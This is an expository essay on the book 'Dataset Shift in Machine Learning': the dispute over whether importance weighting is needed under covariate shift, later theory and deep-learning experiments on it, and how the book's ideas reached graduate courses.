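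Treating every feature as equally easy to delete is another strong assumption. In *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) found that on MNIST an adversary that can delete any pixel equally easily could ruin every classifier they tried with only a few deletions, because the central pixels carry much more information than the corners. They give each feature a value based on how well it predicts the label in the training data, and limit the total value that the adversary can delete. They also limit the size of each weight, which spreads the weights more evenly than the usual penalty does. They prove bounds on the error after deletion. Their classifiers did about as well as Teo and colleagues' method on spam and significantly better on digits, where many pixels carry overlapping information.

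Teo and colleagues extend the worst-case approach to any set of changes, if an algorithm can find the most harmful one. For spam, they let the adversary raise or lower the counts of a limited number of words. The user still has to know which changes preserve the label, since a slight rotation of a 6 is harmless but a large one turns it into a 9.

Adversarial training of neural networks later used the same min-max form, usually limiting how much each pixel may change instead of the number of deletions. Sorting can't find the worst change in a deep network, so training typically approximates it with a few gradient steps. A related approach, distributionally robust optimization, lets the adversary choose the test distribution from a specified set, such as different mixtures of the groups in the training data.

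## The disagreement inside the book: does covariate shift matter if the model is flexible?

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* contains a shared definition of covariate shift but conflicting views on whether a learner should do anything about it. Storkey argues in chapter 1 that a learner with a true model of p(y|x) can ignore the shift. Shimodaira and Sugiyama, whose weighting methods he discusses, think that real models are rarely accurate enough for that.

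### Storkey's argument

Storkey starts with the smoking example in the book's first chapter. A conditional model gives the same prediction at an input x no matter how common x is.

The mail stream shows why importance weights then have nothing to correct. Under the covariate shift, messages with links get a weight of 0.4. A model with a separate spam probability for each kind of message estimates the probability that a message with links is spam as 0.4 × 0.40 / (0.4 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.8. The weight cancels, so the estimate is the same without it.

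Storkey accepts that weighting had improved results in published work, but he calls this "a computational benefit rather than a fundamental modeling benefit". When someone fits a straight line to a curve, weighting makes the line follow the curve near the test inputs but not elsewhere. In his view this changes the model, because the line now describes one region instead of the whole range. The fair comparison is with a model made of many local lines, which fits every region without weights but uses computation on lines that nobody will use for prediction.

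He allows one exception, for cases where someone knows what form the relation takes in the test region but knows little about the rest of the training data, which may be contaminated by other sources. Concentrating on the test region is then probably sound, although he would still try to separate the sources.

This comparison leaves out the choice of how wide each local region should be. Narrow regions follow the curve closely but contain few examples, and a width that suits most of the training data may be wrong where the test inputs fall. Sugiyama's defense of weighting concerns choices like this.

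### Gaussian processes and support vector machines

Storkey's example of a truly conditional model is the Gaussian process. Suppose it has learned from training data D, and we then show it another input x* without the output y*. It has to average over the possible values of y*, and

∫ p(y, y* | x, x*, D) dy* = p(y | x, D).

The prediction at x is therefore unchanged. This property, *Kolmogorov consistency*, means that unlabeled inputs do not affect the predictions, however many there are.

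Storkey says that the support vector machine lacks this property. In a probabilistic reading of the method, a training example contributes the factor exp(−[1 − ya]₊), where a = wᵀx is the classifier's output and [1 − ya]₊ is the hinge loss. For these factors to be probabilities, the values for y = 1 and y = −1 would have to sum to 1. Their actual sum is

Z(a) = exp(−[1 − a]₊) + exp(−[1 + a]₊),

which is 0.74 at a = 0, 1.14 at a = 1, and close to 1 for large a. Storkey follows earlier work by Sollich in dividing each factor by Z and multiplying the whole objective by the same amount to compensate. An input with an unknown label then still contributes Z, which favors classifiers that place it at the edge of the margin. The fit therefore depends on where the inputs are, even without their labels.

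Neither half of this comparison settles the dispute. The standard support vector machine does not use unlabeled inputs, so the dependence comes from the probabilistic interpretation, not from the algorithm people run.

Kolmogorov consistency also doesn't protect a model from covariate shift. Bayesian regression with a straight line is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, so it meets Storkey's criterion. Yet on chapter 6's cubic curve it would learn a line that slopes the wrong way for the test inputs. The criterion concerns unlabeled inputs, but this error comes from where the labeled inputs lie. Storkey's conclusion therefore requires the model to be true, not just to be a Gaussian process.

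### The case from misspecification

As the sample grows, maximum likelihood approaches the parameter θ that minimizes

Σ_x p_tr(x) D(x, θ),

where D(x, θ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true p(y|x) to the model's version of it. This divergence is zero if the two match at x and positive otherwise. If some θ makes it zero at every x, that θ minimizes the sum for any input distribution, and weights are unnecessary. If no θ does, the model has to be wrong somewhere, and p_tr(x) determines where. Weighting replaces p_tr(x) with p_te(x), which moves the errors to places where test inputs are rare.

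Shimodaira showed in 2000 that a correctly specified model should be fitted without correcting for the shift, so he and Storkey agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a practitioner is likely to have such a model. Hansen describes the same situation in terms of the model when he remarks that a covariate shift in the true relation can be a dataset shift for a simpler model.

### The closing comments

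Five contributors give their opinions in chapter 11. They wrote without seeing each other's comments, so they don't answer one another.

Shimodaira begins with the term "covariate shift". At a talk by Sugiyama during a December workshop at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, Shun-ichi Amari, a founder of information geometry, asked why it was called that. Shimodaira, who was in the audience, replied that he had thought of the term for the title of his 2000 paper. He concludes from the question that "my attempt for indicating the context was a failure". He also says the paper's main contribution was the information criterion for deciding how strongly to weight, rather than importance weighting itself.

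Shimodaira had since moved to inferring evolutionary trees from DNA, partly because he had no good application for covariate shift. Researchers in that field kept making their models more elaborate, but the data grew faster, so there was always enough data to show that the models were wrong. He agrees that a better model would remove the problem, but says that good models with a modest number of parameters are hard to find outside very simple applications. Practitioners also like parametric models because they want to interpret the parameters.

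Sugiyama answers the criticism that a complex enough model makes weighting unnecessary. A very complex model has huge variance, so the learner has to choose one that is complex enough but not too complex. That requires estimating the test error of the candidates, including those that are too simple, and ordinary cross-validation gives biased estimates for those. On Hein's checkerboard, for instance, cross-validation would select the vertical line over the rule that always predicts +1, although the line does far worse on the test data. Sugiyama concludes that importance weights are indispensable for choosing a model, even if the chosen model doesn't need them for fitting.

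This is the best argument for weighting in the chapter, but "indispensable" is too strong. Weighted cross-validation is noisy when a few examples have large weights, and a learner with some labeled test data can compare the candidates directly.

Storkey does not return to the dispute, but says the hard part is knowing which shifts are possible, because unlabeled inputs are often the only evidence about the test environment. He expects more from methods that also use a few test labels, and from training data collected in several environments. If the differences between those environments resemble the difference between training and test, they show what kind of shift to expect.

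**Gretton** largely agrees with Storkey, although his own chapter proposes a weighting method. He says weighting may not help if the model is correct and its settings are right, which is consistent with his chapter's mixed results. He makes an exception for local learning, which fits a separate model around one or a few test points. He also repeats the chapter's argument that weighting is useful when there are good reasons to choose a simple model, and adds the example of brain imaging, where linear classifiers are popular.

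Ben-David criticizes both sides. He calls the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless the learner also restricts the possible labeling functions, because a single fixed function can label every training input 1 and every test input 0, as in his hundredth-digit example. The assumption would have content if the learner also assumed that a linear function approximates the labels well. He also warns that large-capacity models overfit, and dismisses results about infinite samples, including those for universal kernels, as irrelevant to real learning tasks.

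That last criticism applies to the proof that kernel mean matching finds the true weights with unlimited data. It applies less to the method itself, which treats nearby inputs alike and so makes the kind of assumption Ben-David asks for. None of the book's main algorithms estimates weights by counting how often each input occurs, so his objection to that approach does not apply to them.

### What a flexible model needs

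The claim that flexibility is enough has a short proof under certain conditions. Let f be the true regression function and f̂ the learned one, and suppose that no importance weight exceeds B. Then

E_te[(f̂ − f)²] = E_tr[w (f̂ − f)²] ≤ B E_tr[(f̂ − f)²].

A learner that approaches f on the training distribution therefore also approaches it on the test distribution, without using weights. This requires a model rich enough to approximate f, a sample large enough to learn it, and training inputs that cover the test inputs well enough for B to be finite. With B = 20, an average squared distance of 0.01 on the training distribution guarantees only that the distance on the test distribution is at most 0.2.

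Weighting needs the same coverage. It can work without a flexible model, but it requires good estimates of the weights and enough examples to offset the extra variance.

Flexibility does not help if the training data doesn't cover the kinds of inputs the model will face. For example, a message can have a link, an attachment, both or neither, but the old mail might contain no messages with both.

| Message | Share of old mail | Share that is spam |
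|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 20% |
| Link only | 30% | 80% |
| Attachment only | 20% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | unknown |

A model with four separate probabilities is certain to contain the truth. But the likelihood of the old mail doesn't depend on the fourth probability, so no amount of old mail will help estimate it.

A simpler model might assume that a link and an attachment each multiply the odds of spam by a fixed factor. The odds are 1/4 with neither, 4 with only a link and 1 with only an attachment, so the factors are 16 and 4. For messages with both, the model predicts odds of 1/4 × 16 × 4 = 16, or a 94% probability of spam. It can make this prediction only because it assumes the factors are fixed, and the prediction would be wrong if most messages with both were invoices from suppliers.

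### Later theory on correct and incorrect models

The strongest later result on Storkey's side is in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023). Shimodaira had shown that ordinary maximum likelihood is the best of the weighted likelihood methods in large samples if the model is correct. Ge and colleagues prove that no method of any kind can beat it by more than a constant factor in the worst case, once the sample is large enough. The result does not require bounded importance weights.

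The excess test loss is then roughly proportional to

Tr(I_te I_tr⁻¹) / n,

where I_tr and I_te are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much an average training or test example reveals about the parameters. For a model with a separate probability for each kind of message, the trace works out as the sum of the importance weights, Σ_x p_te(x)/p_tr(x). A kind that makes up 1% of the old mail and 30% of the new contributes 30 to this sum, compared with 1 if there were no shift. So even a correct model pays for a shift. The theorem says that weighting cannot reduce the cost.

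It can increase the cost considerably. In one of the paper's examples, a linear regression has d independent standard Gaussian inputs, and the test inputs can have a different mean. If the means are a distance r apart and the spread is unchanged, the trace is d + r². For the weighted fit, the corresponding large-sample quantity is

e^(r²) × (d − 1 + (1 + 4r²)/(1 + r²)).

The table gives both for ten inputs.

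| Distance between the means | Ordinary fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 31 |
| 2 | 14 | 677 |

At a distance of 2, the weighted fit needs about 48 times as many examples for the same accuracy.

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models make the well-specified case increasingly relevant. But their theorem assumes an invertible Fisher information matrix, and the upper bound for maximum likelihood also assumes a unique best fit. A neural network with more parameters than examples normally satisfies neither assumption. The required sample size also grows quickly with the number of parameters, d. In their logistic regression example, the threshold is of order d⁴ even for a small shift, though they say this may not be tight. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the result as one for well-specified, low-dimensional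 problems.

The same paper by Ge and colleagues also supports Shimodaira. For some misspecified models, ordinary maximum likelihood converges to the wrong answer while the weighted version converges to the right one. In some specially constructed examples, no method does substantially better than weighting. The guarantee for weighting requires bounded weights.

The answer is less simple for kernel methods, because their function families can be infinite-dimensional. Ge and colleagues report a result by Ma and coauthors for kernel regression with a correct model. If the importance weights are bounded, the unweighted method is optimal with the right penalty. If they are unbounded but have a finite average square, the optimal method uses weights and cuts off the largest ones. Weighting can therefore speed up learning even when a flexible model contains the true function.

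A flexible family can also fail to contain the true function, for example if the family has only smooth functions and the true one jumps. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that kernel regression then approaches the best approximation for whichever distribution the weights represent, which is the training distribution if there are no weights. This extends Shimodaira's argument beyond models with a few parameters. Weighting matters less as the family grows, because the best approximations for the training and test distributions both get closer to the true function.

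A practitioner usually doesn't know whether the model is correct. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) avoids choosing between the two positions by averaging several fits of a linear model. Each fit raises the importance weights to a different exponent, from 0 (no weights) to 1 (full weights). To choose the average, the method compares each combination with the fully weighted fit and corrects for the noise the two share, much as chapter 7 does. If the model is wrong, the error approaches that of the best possible average. If the model is right, the unweighted fit is the best choice, and the method increasingly favors it as the sample grows.

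That last property requires a penalty that increases with the sample size, so the usual fixed penalty is not enough. The theory also assumes that the importance weights are bounded and accurately estimated.

### Deep networks

A large neural network can usually fit every training label, so it seems to be the kind of rich model Storkey has in mind. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested how weights affect such a network. They trained it to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs, and ran the training for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

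Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end there was no clear relation, and test accuracy was between 80% and 85% throughout. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on an image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is for majority votes over nine runs and the 78% is for single runs, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

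The effect of the weighting can take a long time to fade. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four epochs, but the most extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle. Someone who stopped at the usual point would still see an effect.

These weights depend on the class, not on the input density. But if every image has only one correct label, a change in the proportion of cats changes p(x) but not p(y|x), so it is also a covariate shift.

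The experiment supports Storkey in that a model able to fit every training example has no errors for weighting to move from some examples to others, but it does not show that such a model is immune to shift. When Byrd and Lipton removed many of the images of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting did not correct this. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of weighting, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

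*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains why the effect of importance weights fades during training. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the usual losses approaches the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights are. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including an example three times, and copies of a point do not move that boundary. The weights change only how fast the classifier approaches it, which is very slowly. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so it takes a million steps to halve the bound reached at 1,000.

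Suppose two training examples have feature vectors of length 1 at right angles, and one of them has a weight of 256. With the exponential loss and gradient descent in very small steps from zero, an example with weight w has a margin of log(1 + wt) after time t.

| Training time t | Margin of the heavier example, relative to the other |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 1 |

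Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the importance weights' lack of effect to the loss function rather than the network's size. The usual losses fall exponentially as the margin z grows. If the loss falls only like 1/z, the final boundary depends on the weights. In the two-example problem, the margins end up proportional to the cube roots of the weights, so an example with weight 256 gets a margin 6.3 times as large as one with weight 1.

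The cube root also explains why the paper recommends surprisingly large weights. In very high dimensions, training examples are nearly at right angles to each other. If one class has τ times as many examples as the other, the smaller class needs weights of about τ³, not τ, to have equal influence. In the setting Wang and colleagues analyze, these weights can bring the test error close to zero, while the widest-margin boundary has an error of at least 12.5% if the imbalance is severe.

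They then trained networks past the point of fitting every label. One task used cats and dogs in a 10:1 ratio for training and in equal numbers for testing. The other was to recognize hair color in celebrity photographs, where the four groups defined by hair color and sex had between 33 and 1,446 training images but equal numbers of test images. When both losses were weighted, the new one beat the usual one on both tasks, by as much as 9% in accuracy. Stopping training early improved the results with both losses. These results favor Sugiyama's side, since the networks were flexible enough to fit all the training data and weighting still improved them.

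Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) look at the early phase more closely in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but took until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, a class with R times as many examples is learned about √R times as fast, and suitable weights make the speeds equal. The final fit to the training data is the same with or without weights, so the benefit depends on when training stops.

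Another approach, in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), is to estimate the density ratio from features the network has learned, which are fewer than the original inputs, and then fit a weighted predictor to those features. This version had the highest mean accuracy of four variants across six datasets. Its error bounds depend on the number of learned features instead of the number of inputs, provided that the features keep the information needed for prediction. Unlabeled test data cannot show whether this condition holds, which is the problem Ben-David's example of the hundredth digit illustrates.

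## How the book reached graduate reading lists

A few graduate lecturers have used *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* directly, most often Storkey's opening chapter. Others teach many of the same ideas from later papers, textbooks and blog posts.

### Safe autonomy at Pennsylvania

The University of Pennsylvania's 2019 course *Topics in Safe Autonomy* had two sessions on dataset shift, on February 5 and 7. Its web folder holds a PDF of the whole book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues.

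James Weimer, a co-instructor, gave the lecture. His *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems* (2019) lists four readings and names a person to give a two- or three-minute impromptu overview of each. Weimer took the book himself, and three students took the other readings, which were the 2012 survey by Moreno-Torres and four co-authors and two papers on detecting shifts. The list names no chapter of the book, gives its year as 2017 and omits its first editor.

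Weimer defines dataset shift in the words of the book's preface, but his three kinds (covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift) match those in the 2012 survey. He omits domain shift and source component shift. His slide reads "too hard to do anything … good luck" for dataset shift in general.

One of his examples shows how much this scheme depends on causal direction. A monitor has to detect whether a patient is moving. Its input x is the difference between heart rate readings from a pulse oximeter and an electrocardiogram, because movement disturbs the oximeter. In the six training cases, x is about 0.5 for still patients and about 2 for moving patients, so the classifier predicts movement when x is above 1. If the values for moving patients then fall to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the classifier misses two of the three.

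Weimer uses these numbers to illustrate covariate shift in a problem where x causes y, and concept shift in a problem where y causes x, such as the heart rate monitor. A student can't tell from either name what to do about the missed cases. A student with Storkey's list might ask whether the hospital had bought oximeters that cope better with movement. Such a purchase would cause something close to a domain shift, and the student could try to convert the new readings to the old scale.

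Most of the lecture is about detecting a shift with standard statistical tests, a topic that has no chapter in the book. Weimer warns that these tests don't measure whether the classifier still works. In another of his examples, the three higher values rise to about 2.5. With enough data, a test would detect that change too, but the classifier would make no errors.

### Storkey's pages at MIT

Slides from three years of MIT's course Machine Learning for Healthcare show roughly when the book entered the course. In *Robustness to dataset shift*, the lecture for spring 2019, David Sontag cites neither the book nor Storkey. He covers transfer learning and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. One of his main examples is a hospital that changes its electronic record system, so that the same event gets a different code. The researchers he cites handled this by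 mapping both sets of codes to a shared vocabulary. Storkey would call the problem domain shift, but Sontag does not use the term.

He does use it a year later, in *Dataset Shift*. His slides reproduce two pages of Storkey's chapter, with the causal graphs for simple covariate shift and domain shift. One of his examples is the switch from ICD-9, a standard list of diagnosis codes, to its successor, ICD-10. If each code is a separate input, no old record contains the new codes, so the old and new inputs do not overlap. A hospital can instead translate the new codes into old ones. The two lists don't match one to one, so an old code may then cover a different set of patients than before, which is a domain shift.

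Sontag adds a third kind, "label shift", in which the labels change meaning. His example is a diabetes label that software derives from medical records. The slide credits the whole list to the book, but Storkey does not list this kind. Most later authors use "label shift" for what Storkey calls prior probability shift.

Sontag also borrows Storkey's example of a straight line fitted to curved data. He uses it to introduce importance weighting as a remedy for people who have too little data for a flexible model, whereas Storkey uses it to argue that weighting has only a computational benefit. Just before this, Sontag states as a theorem that a learner with unlimited data and sufficient overlap needs no correction for covariate shift. His students therefore saw both sides of the book's main dispute, though the slides don't mention that the contributors disagreed.

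Manolis Kellis gave the lecture in 2023, using slides he credits to Sontag, Monica Agrawal and Michael Oberst. In *Dataset Shift*, Kellis still cites the book for domain shift and Storkey for the straight line. He defines label shift in the usual way, using a change in how common a disease is as the example, but on a later slide he still explains it as a change in what "diabetes" means.

The slides from both years also give the book's title as "Dataset in Machine Learning". Kellis seems to have inherited the citations along with the slides, so the 2023 lecture is weak evidence of continuing interest in the book.

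### A presentation of the whole chapter

Desh Raj's slides, *When Training and Test Sets are Different*, cover all six of Storkey's kinds of dataset shift, which neither Weimer nor the MIT lecturers do. The slides are undated, and Raj doesn't say whether he made them for a course or a reading group.

Raj also keeps Storkey's argument about weighting, including the comparison of one weighted line with many local ones. He repeats Storkey's distinction between dataset shift and transfer learning. In dataset shift, the learner has data from one environment and makes predictions in a closely related one. Transfer learning is more general and uses information from various environments to help in a new one.

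His outline leaves out the chapter's five pages on Gaussian process methods. Someone who saw only the slides would learn the names and causes of the six kinds of dataset shift, but not the one method that Storkey works out in full.

### The same ideas from other publications

Students elsewhere learned that method without the book. In December 2019, a lecturer at Tampere University taught covariate shift from Storkey and Sugiyama's conference paper on mixture regression (Tampere University, 2019). In the slides, the lecturer fit cubic curves rather than Gaussian processes to each of the two sources.

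Other contributors' ideas also reached courses through their own papers. In his 2019 lecture, Sontag cited a 2006 paper by Ben-David and colleagues for adaptation without test labels. The Columbia course *Topics in Trustworthy AI* assigns *A theory of learning from different domains*, a later paper by Ben-David and others that includes a version of the bound in his chapter.

The MIT lecturers recommend testing for shift with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, the distance between two samples' average features. Kernel mean matching minimizes this distance in chapter 8, but the lecturers' slides cite a 2012 journal article by Gretton and others rather than the chapter.

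They also suggest training a classifier to distinguish one dataset from the other, the method used in chapter 9 to estimate importance weights. In an example that Sontag credits to Ken Jung, a model separated wound patients' 2013 records from earlier ones with an AUC of 0.98. This is strong evidence of a shift, but it also suggests that weighting would work poorly, because most of the old records would get weights near zero.

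Alex Smola, who wrote the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* with Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, also co-wrote chapters 8 and 10 of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. The textbook's section *Environment and Distribution Shift* says that label shift is a reasonable assumption when y causes x, as when diseases cause symptoms. Storkey's chapter makes the same connection, but it isn't necessarily the textbook's source, because Schölkopf and colleagues also made the connection in 2012.

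The textbook adds that label shift and covariate shift can occur together if x determines y, as in Byrd and Lipton's experiment with cats and dogs.

The longest route goes through blog posts. In *Safety*, a presentation on distribution shift from about 2025, Gampa, Su and colleagues take three types of shift (covariate, prior probability and concept) from two blog posts. What appears to be a copy of one post, on Experfy, links its definition of dataset shift to a PDF on Sam Roweis's website. The PDF is probably the book's chapter 10, which Roweis co-wrote. If so, the students got the book's definition third-hand.

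They illustrate the problem with a health insurer that trains a model on people under 30 and then uses it on people of all ages. They list habits and genetics as inputs, but not age. Without age, p(y|x) changes because a 60-year-old is more likely to fall ill than a 25-year-old with the same habits. If age were an input, the change could be a covariate shift, but importance weights would be undefined for customers over 30 because the training data contain nobody that old. Storkey's and Hein's chapters would have helped the students distinguish these cases.

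### Changes in the terms

Eric Wong taught a different course at Pennsylvania in September 2022. In *Distribution shift*, Wong (2022) also names three kinds of shift: covariate, label and concept. He credits a talk by Chelsea Finn and course notes by Chip Huyen, but does not list the book.

Wong's notes first describe covariate shift as a change in the features while the distribution of labels stays the same. That definition would exclude the covariate shift in the first section's mail stream, where the share of spam falls from 50% to 32%. The formula later in the notes correctly keeps p(y|x) fixed instead. He also counts a change from 50% dogs to 90% dogs as a covariate shift, which is right only if each picture has one correct label.

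Students who take more than one of these courses would find two terms particularly confusing.

| | Label shift | Domain shift |
|---|---|---|
| Storkey's chapter | Calls a change in p(y) alone "prior probability shift" | The recorded inputs change meaning |
| Sontag, 2020 | The labels change meaning | The recorded inputs change meaning |
| Wong, 2022 | p(y) changes, but one example is a change in what counts as a dog | A kind of covariate shift, such as from clip art to photographs |
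| Kellis, 2023 | p(y) changes, but one example is a change in what "diabetes" means | The way the inputs are derived changes |

The type of dataset shift affects what a student would do. If flu becomes more common, a hospital can correct its model's predictions using the new share of patients with flu. But that correction is wrong if doctors change what they call flu, and the hospital then needs new labels.

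### What the other courses show

Many lecturers cover dataset shift without listing the book. The clearest example is Evan Shelhamer's syllabus for *Adaptation & Adaptive Computation* at the University of British Columbia (Shelhamer, 2025), because it lists so many publications. It has a section on domain adaptation and includes papers going back to 2000, but it lists neither the book nor Storkey. The course is mainly about updating a model while it is in use, and most of the papers on that topic date from 2020 or later.

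The reading list for the University of Pennsylvania's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026) includes the label shift paper by Lipton, Wang and Smola. The paper criticizes Storkey's method for estimating an unknown class share, so students who read it will at least come across the method.

Two other syllabi don't show whether the courses used the book. For *Advanced Machine Learning* at Johns Hopkins, Liu (2022) recommends two books, one on fairness and one on the ethics of algorithms. The course also covered distribution shift, but Liu posted the other readings on Blackboard, which outsiders can't see. For *Machine Learning Challenges in the Real World* at Oregon State, Wagstaff (2023) lists class imbalance, sampling bias and domain shift, all of which Storkey's chapter covers, but the syllabus includes no readings.

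A listing is also weak evidence that students read any of the book. At Pennsylvania in 2019, an instructor gave a two- or three-minute overview of it, and the PDF in the folder shows only that someone put it there. The syllabi still online are not enough to estimate what share of all courses used the book, because lecturers who publish their materials may differ from those who don't, and a search for the title will mostly find people who used it.

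### Why lecturers chose Storkey's chapter

Weimer's lecture, the MIT course and Raj's slides each use the book directly. Two of them rely on Storkey's chapter, and the third uses a definition from the preface. None singles out the chapters by Hein, by Hansen, by Kanamori and Shimodaira, or by Sugiyama and colleagues. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but there are good reasons to expect one.

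Storkey's chapter is easy to assign because it is free online, but so is Corfield's, and none of these lecturers uses that one. The book's paperback came out in June 2022, too late to have influenced the courses of 2019 and 2020.

The format of Storkey's chapter probably matters more. It gives each kind of shift a name, a causal graph and everyday examples, so a lecturer can explain one in a few minutes. Sontag could put whole pages of it on his slides. Corfield's argument about induction takes longer to explain and doesn't give students a method to apply.

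The chapters on theory and algorithms also had more alternatives. A lecturer who wants to teach Ben-David's bound or Gretton's kernel distance can assign a paper by the same researchers, often with more detail than the chapter. Storkey's chapter is the original source for the six kinds of shift. The nearest substitute is the 2012 survey, and Weimer's lecture suggests that the survey can replace the chapter even in a course that lists the whole book.

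## What the book led students to see as the main problem

Most of the methods in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* address the same problem. A learner has one labeled training set and one unlabeled test set. Both have the same features, possible outputs and p(y|x), and the training distribution covers every kind of input that the test distribution can produce. But the mix of inputs differs, so a model fitted to the training data, or an estimate of its error, may be wrong for the test data. The methods try to correct the model or the estimate for this difference.

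Anyone can check this against the text. Students' conclusions are harder to establish, and the only evidence for them is how later courses and papers define the problem.

### Counting the chapters

The book has ten chapters, not counting the closing comments. Chapters 6 to 9 make all of these assumptions and fill 92 of about 200 pages.

| Chapter | Data from the test environment | Does the relation of outputs to inputs stay the same? |
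|---|---|---|
| 1, Storkey | Unlabeled inputs | In one of six kinds of shift |
| 2, Corfield | No fixed setting | No fixed setting |
| 3, Hein | Unlabeled inputs | Only in special cases |
| 4, Hansen | Labeled or unlabeled, depending on the case | In some cases |
| 5, Ben-David | Unlabeled inputs | The main theorem does not require it |
| 6, Kanamori and Shimodaira | The input distribution, mostly treated as known | Yes |
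| 7, Sugiyama and colleagues | Unlabeled inputs | Yes |
| 8, Gretton and colleagues | Unlabeled inputs | Yes |
| 9, Bickel and colleagues | Unlabeled inputs | Yes |
| 10, Globerson and colleagues | None | No |

Storkey, Hein and Ben-David start from the same two datasets but allow p(y|x) to change, so seven of the ten chapters share at least the basic setup. Corfield uses no fixed setup, Hansen's simulation uses labeled data from after the shift, and Globerson and colleagues' method needs no test data. None of the book's main methods allows for test cases from a class missing from the training data.

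Two contributors describe a wider problem before narrowing it. One of them, Ben-David, defines *multitask learning* for any number of tasks. It is possible for a set of tasks if some algorithm given data from all of them does better on each task than a separate learner given only that task's data. He then concentrates on two tasks, one for training and one for testing.

Storkey treats dataset shift as the case of transfer learning with two environments, one of which has no labels. In his conclusion he doubts this choice, asking whether, now that data are abundant, one training set and one unlabeled test set "is really the best way of expressing a given problem". With several datasets, a modeler could see how environments differ. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues don't mention this doubt in their preface summary of his chapter, and a student who goes straight to the algorithms won't see it.

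### What later readers took from it

The courses in the previous section provide mixed evidence. Weimer and Wong both taught concept shift alongside covariate shift, so their students learned that p(y|x) can change.

Later papers often use the same vocabulary and emphasize covariate shift. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) names covariate shift and concept shift as the two types of shift that have received particular attention.

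*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a procedure for lenders whose credit-scoring model has become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. The lender first tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does. The framework treats any remaining decline as model degradation, which it links to a change in p(y|x).

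A procedure that starts only when performance declines can miss a change in p(y|x). After the prior probability shift in the mail stream, a filter that flags every link still misclassifies 20% of messages, because it flags more legitimate mail but misses less spam. A user who tracks only the overall error rate would have no reason to investigate.

These papers show that the framing is common, but not that it came from the book. Shimodaira had defined covariate shift nine years before the book, and the credit framework cites a 2008 paper by Sugiyama and others for density ratios.

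*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) cites the book for distributions that change over time, but cites other work for unrepresentative training data and for adversaries who alter test inputs. The book also has chapters on both of those topics, so even researchers who cite it may associate it with only part of its contents.

### Which shifts occur in practice

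*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, which Liu, Wang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023, is the best-known test of the emphasis on covariate shift. They used five tabular datasets, three from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and two covering taxi trips and traffic accidents. They tested 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations, usually training them on data from one place and testing them on data from another.

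To separate the causes of a fall in accuracy, they used an existing method that compares models on a *shared* input distribution, with density proportional to

p_tr(x) p_te(x) / (p_tr(x) + p_te(x)).

This density is highest for inputs that are common in both environments. The calculation goes from the training distribution to the shared inputs with the old p(y|x), then to the same inputs with the new p(y|x), and finally to the test distribution. The inputs don't change in the middle step, so any loss of accuracy there is due to the change in p(y|x). Inputs that occur in only one environment have no weight in the shared distribution, so the method counts errors on them as covariate shift.

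The table gives the results for seven selected shifts. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy on the training population predicts its accuracy on the test population, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Training → test | What the model predicts | Fall in accuracy, in points | Share due to a changed relation of outputs to inputs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi trip of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
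| California → Puerto Rico | Income of at least $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California → Oregon | Severe accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Mostly younger → mostly older | Income of at least $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

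Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially because they found few natural ones in which covariate shift dominated. The R² column matters for choosing a model because, when p(y|x) had changed most, the models that did best on the old population were often not the best on the new one.

Changes in p(y|x) accounted for most of the loss in 87.2% of the 169 natural pairs of training and test populations, though the paper's introduction gives 80%. Liu and colleagues describe the 169 both as every possible pair in their settings and as pairs that lost more than eight points of accuracy. The first description matches the number of test populations. The second can't be true of all 169, because one of them, New York from 2010 to 2017, lost only 6.4 points. The pattern is clear under either description, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

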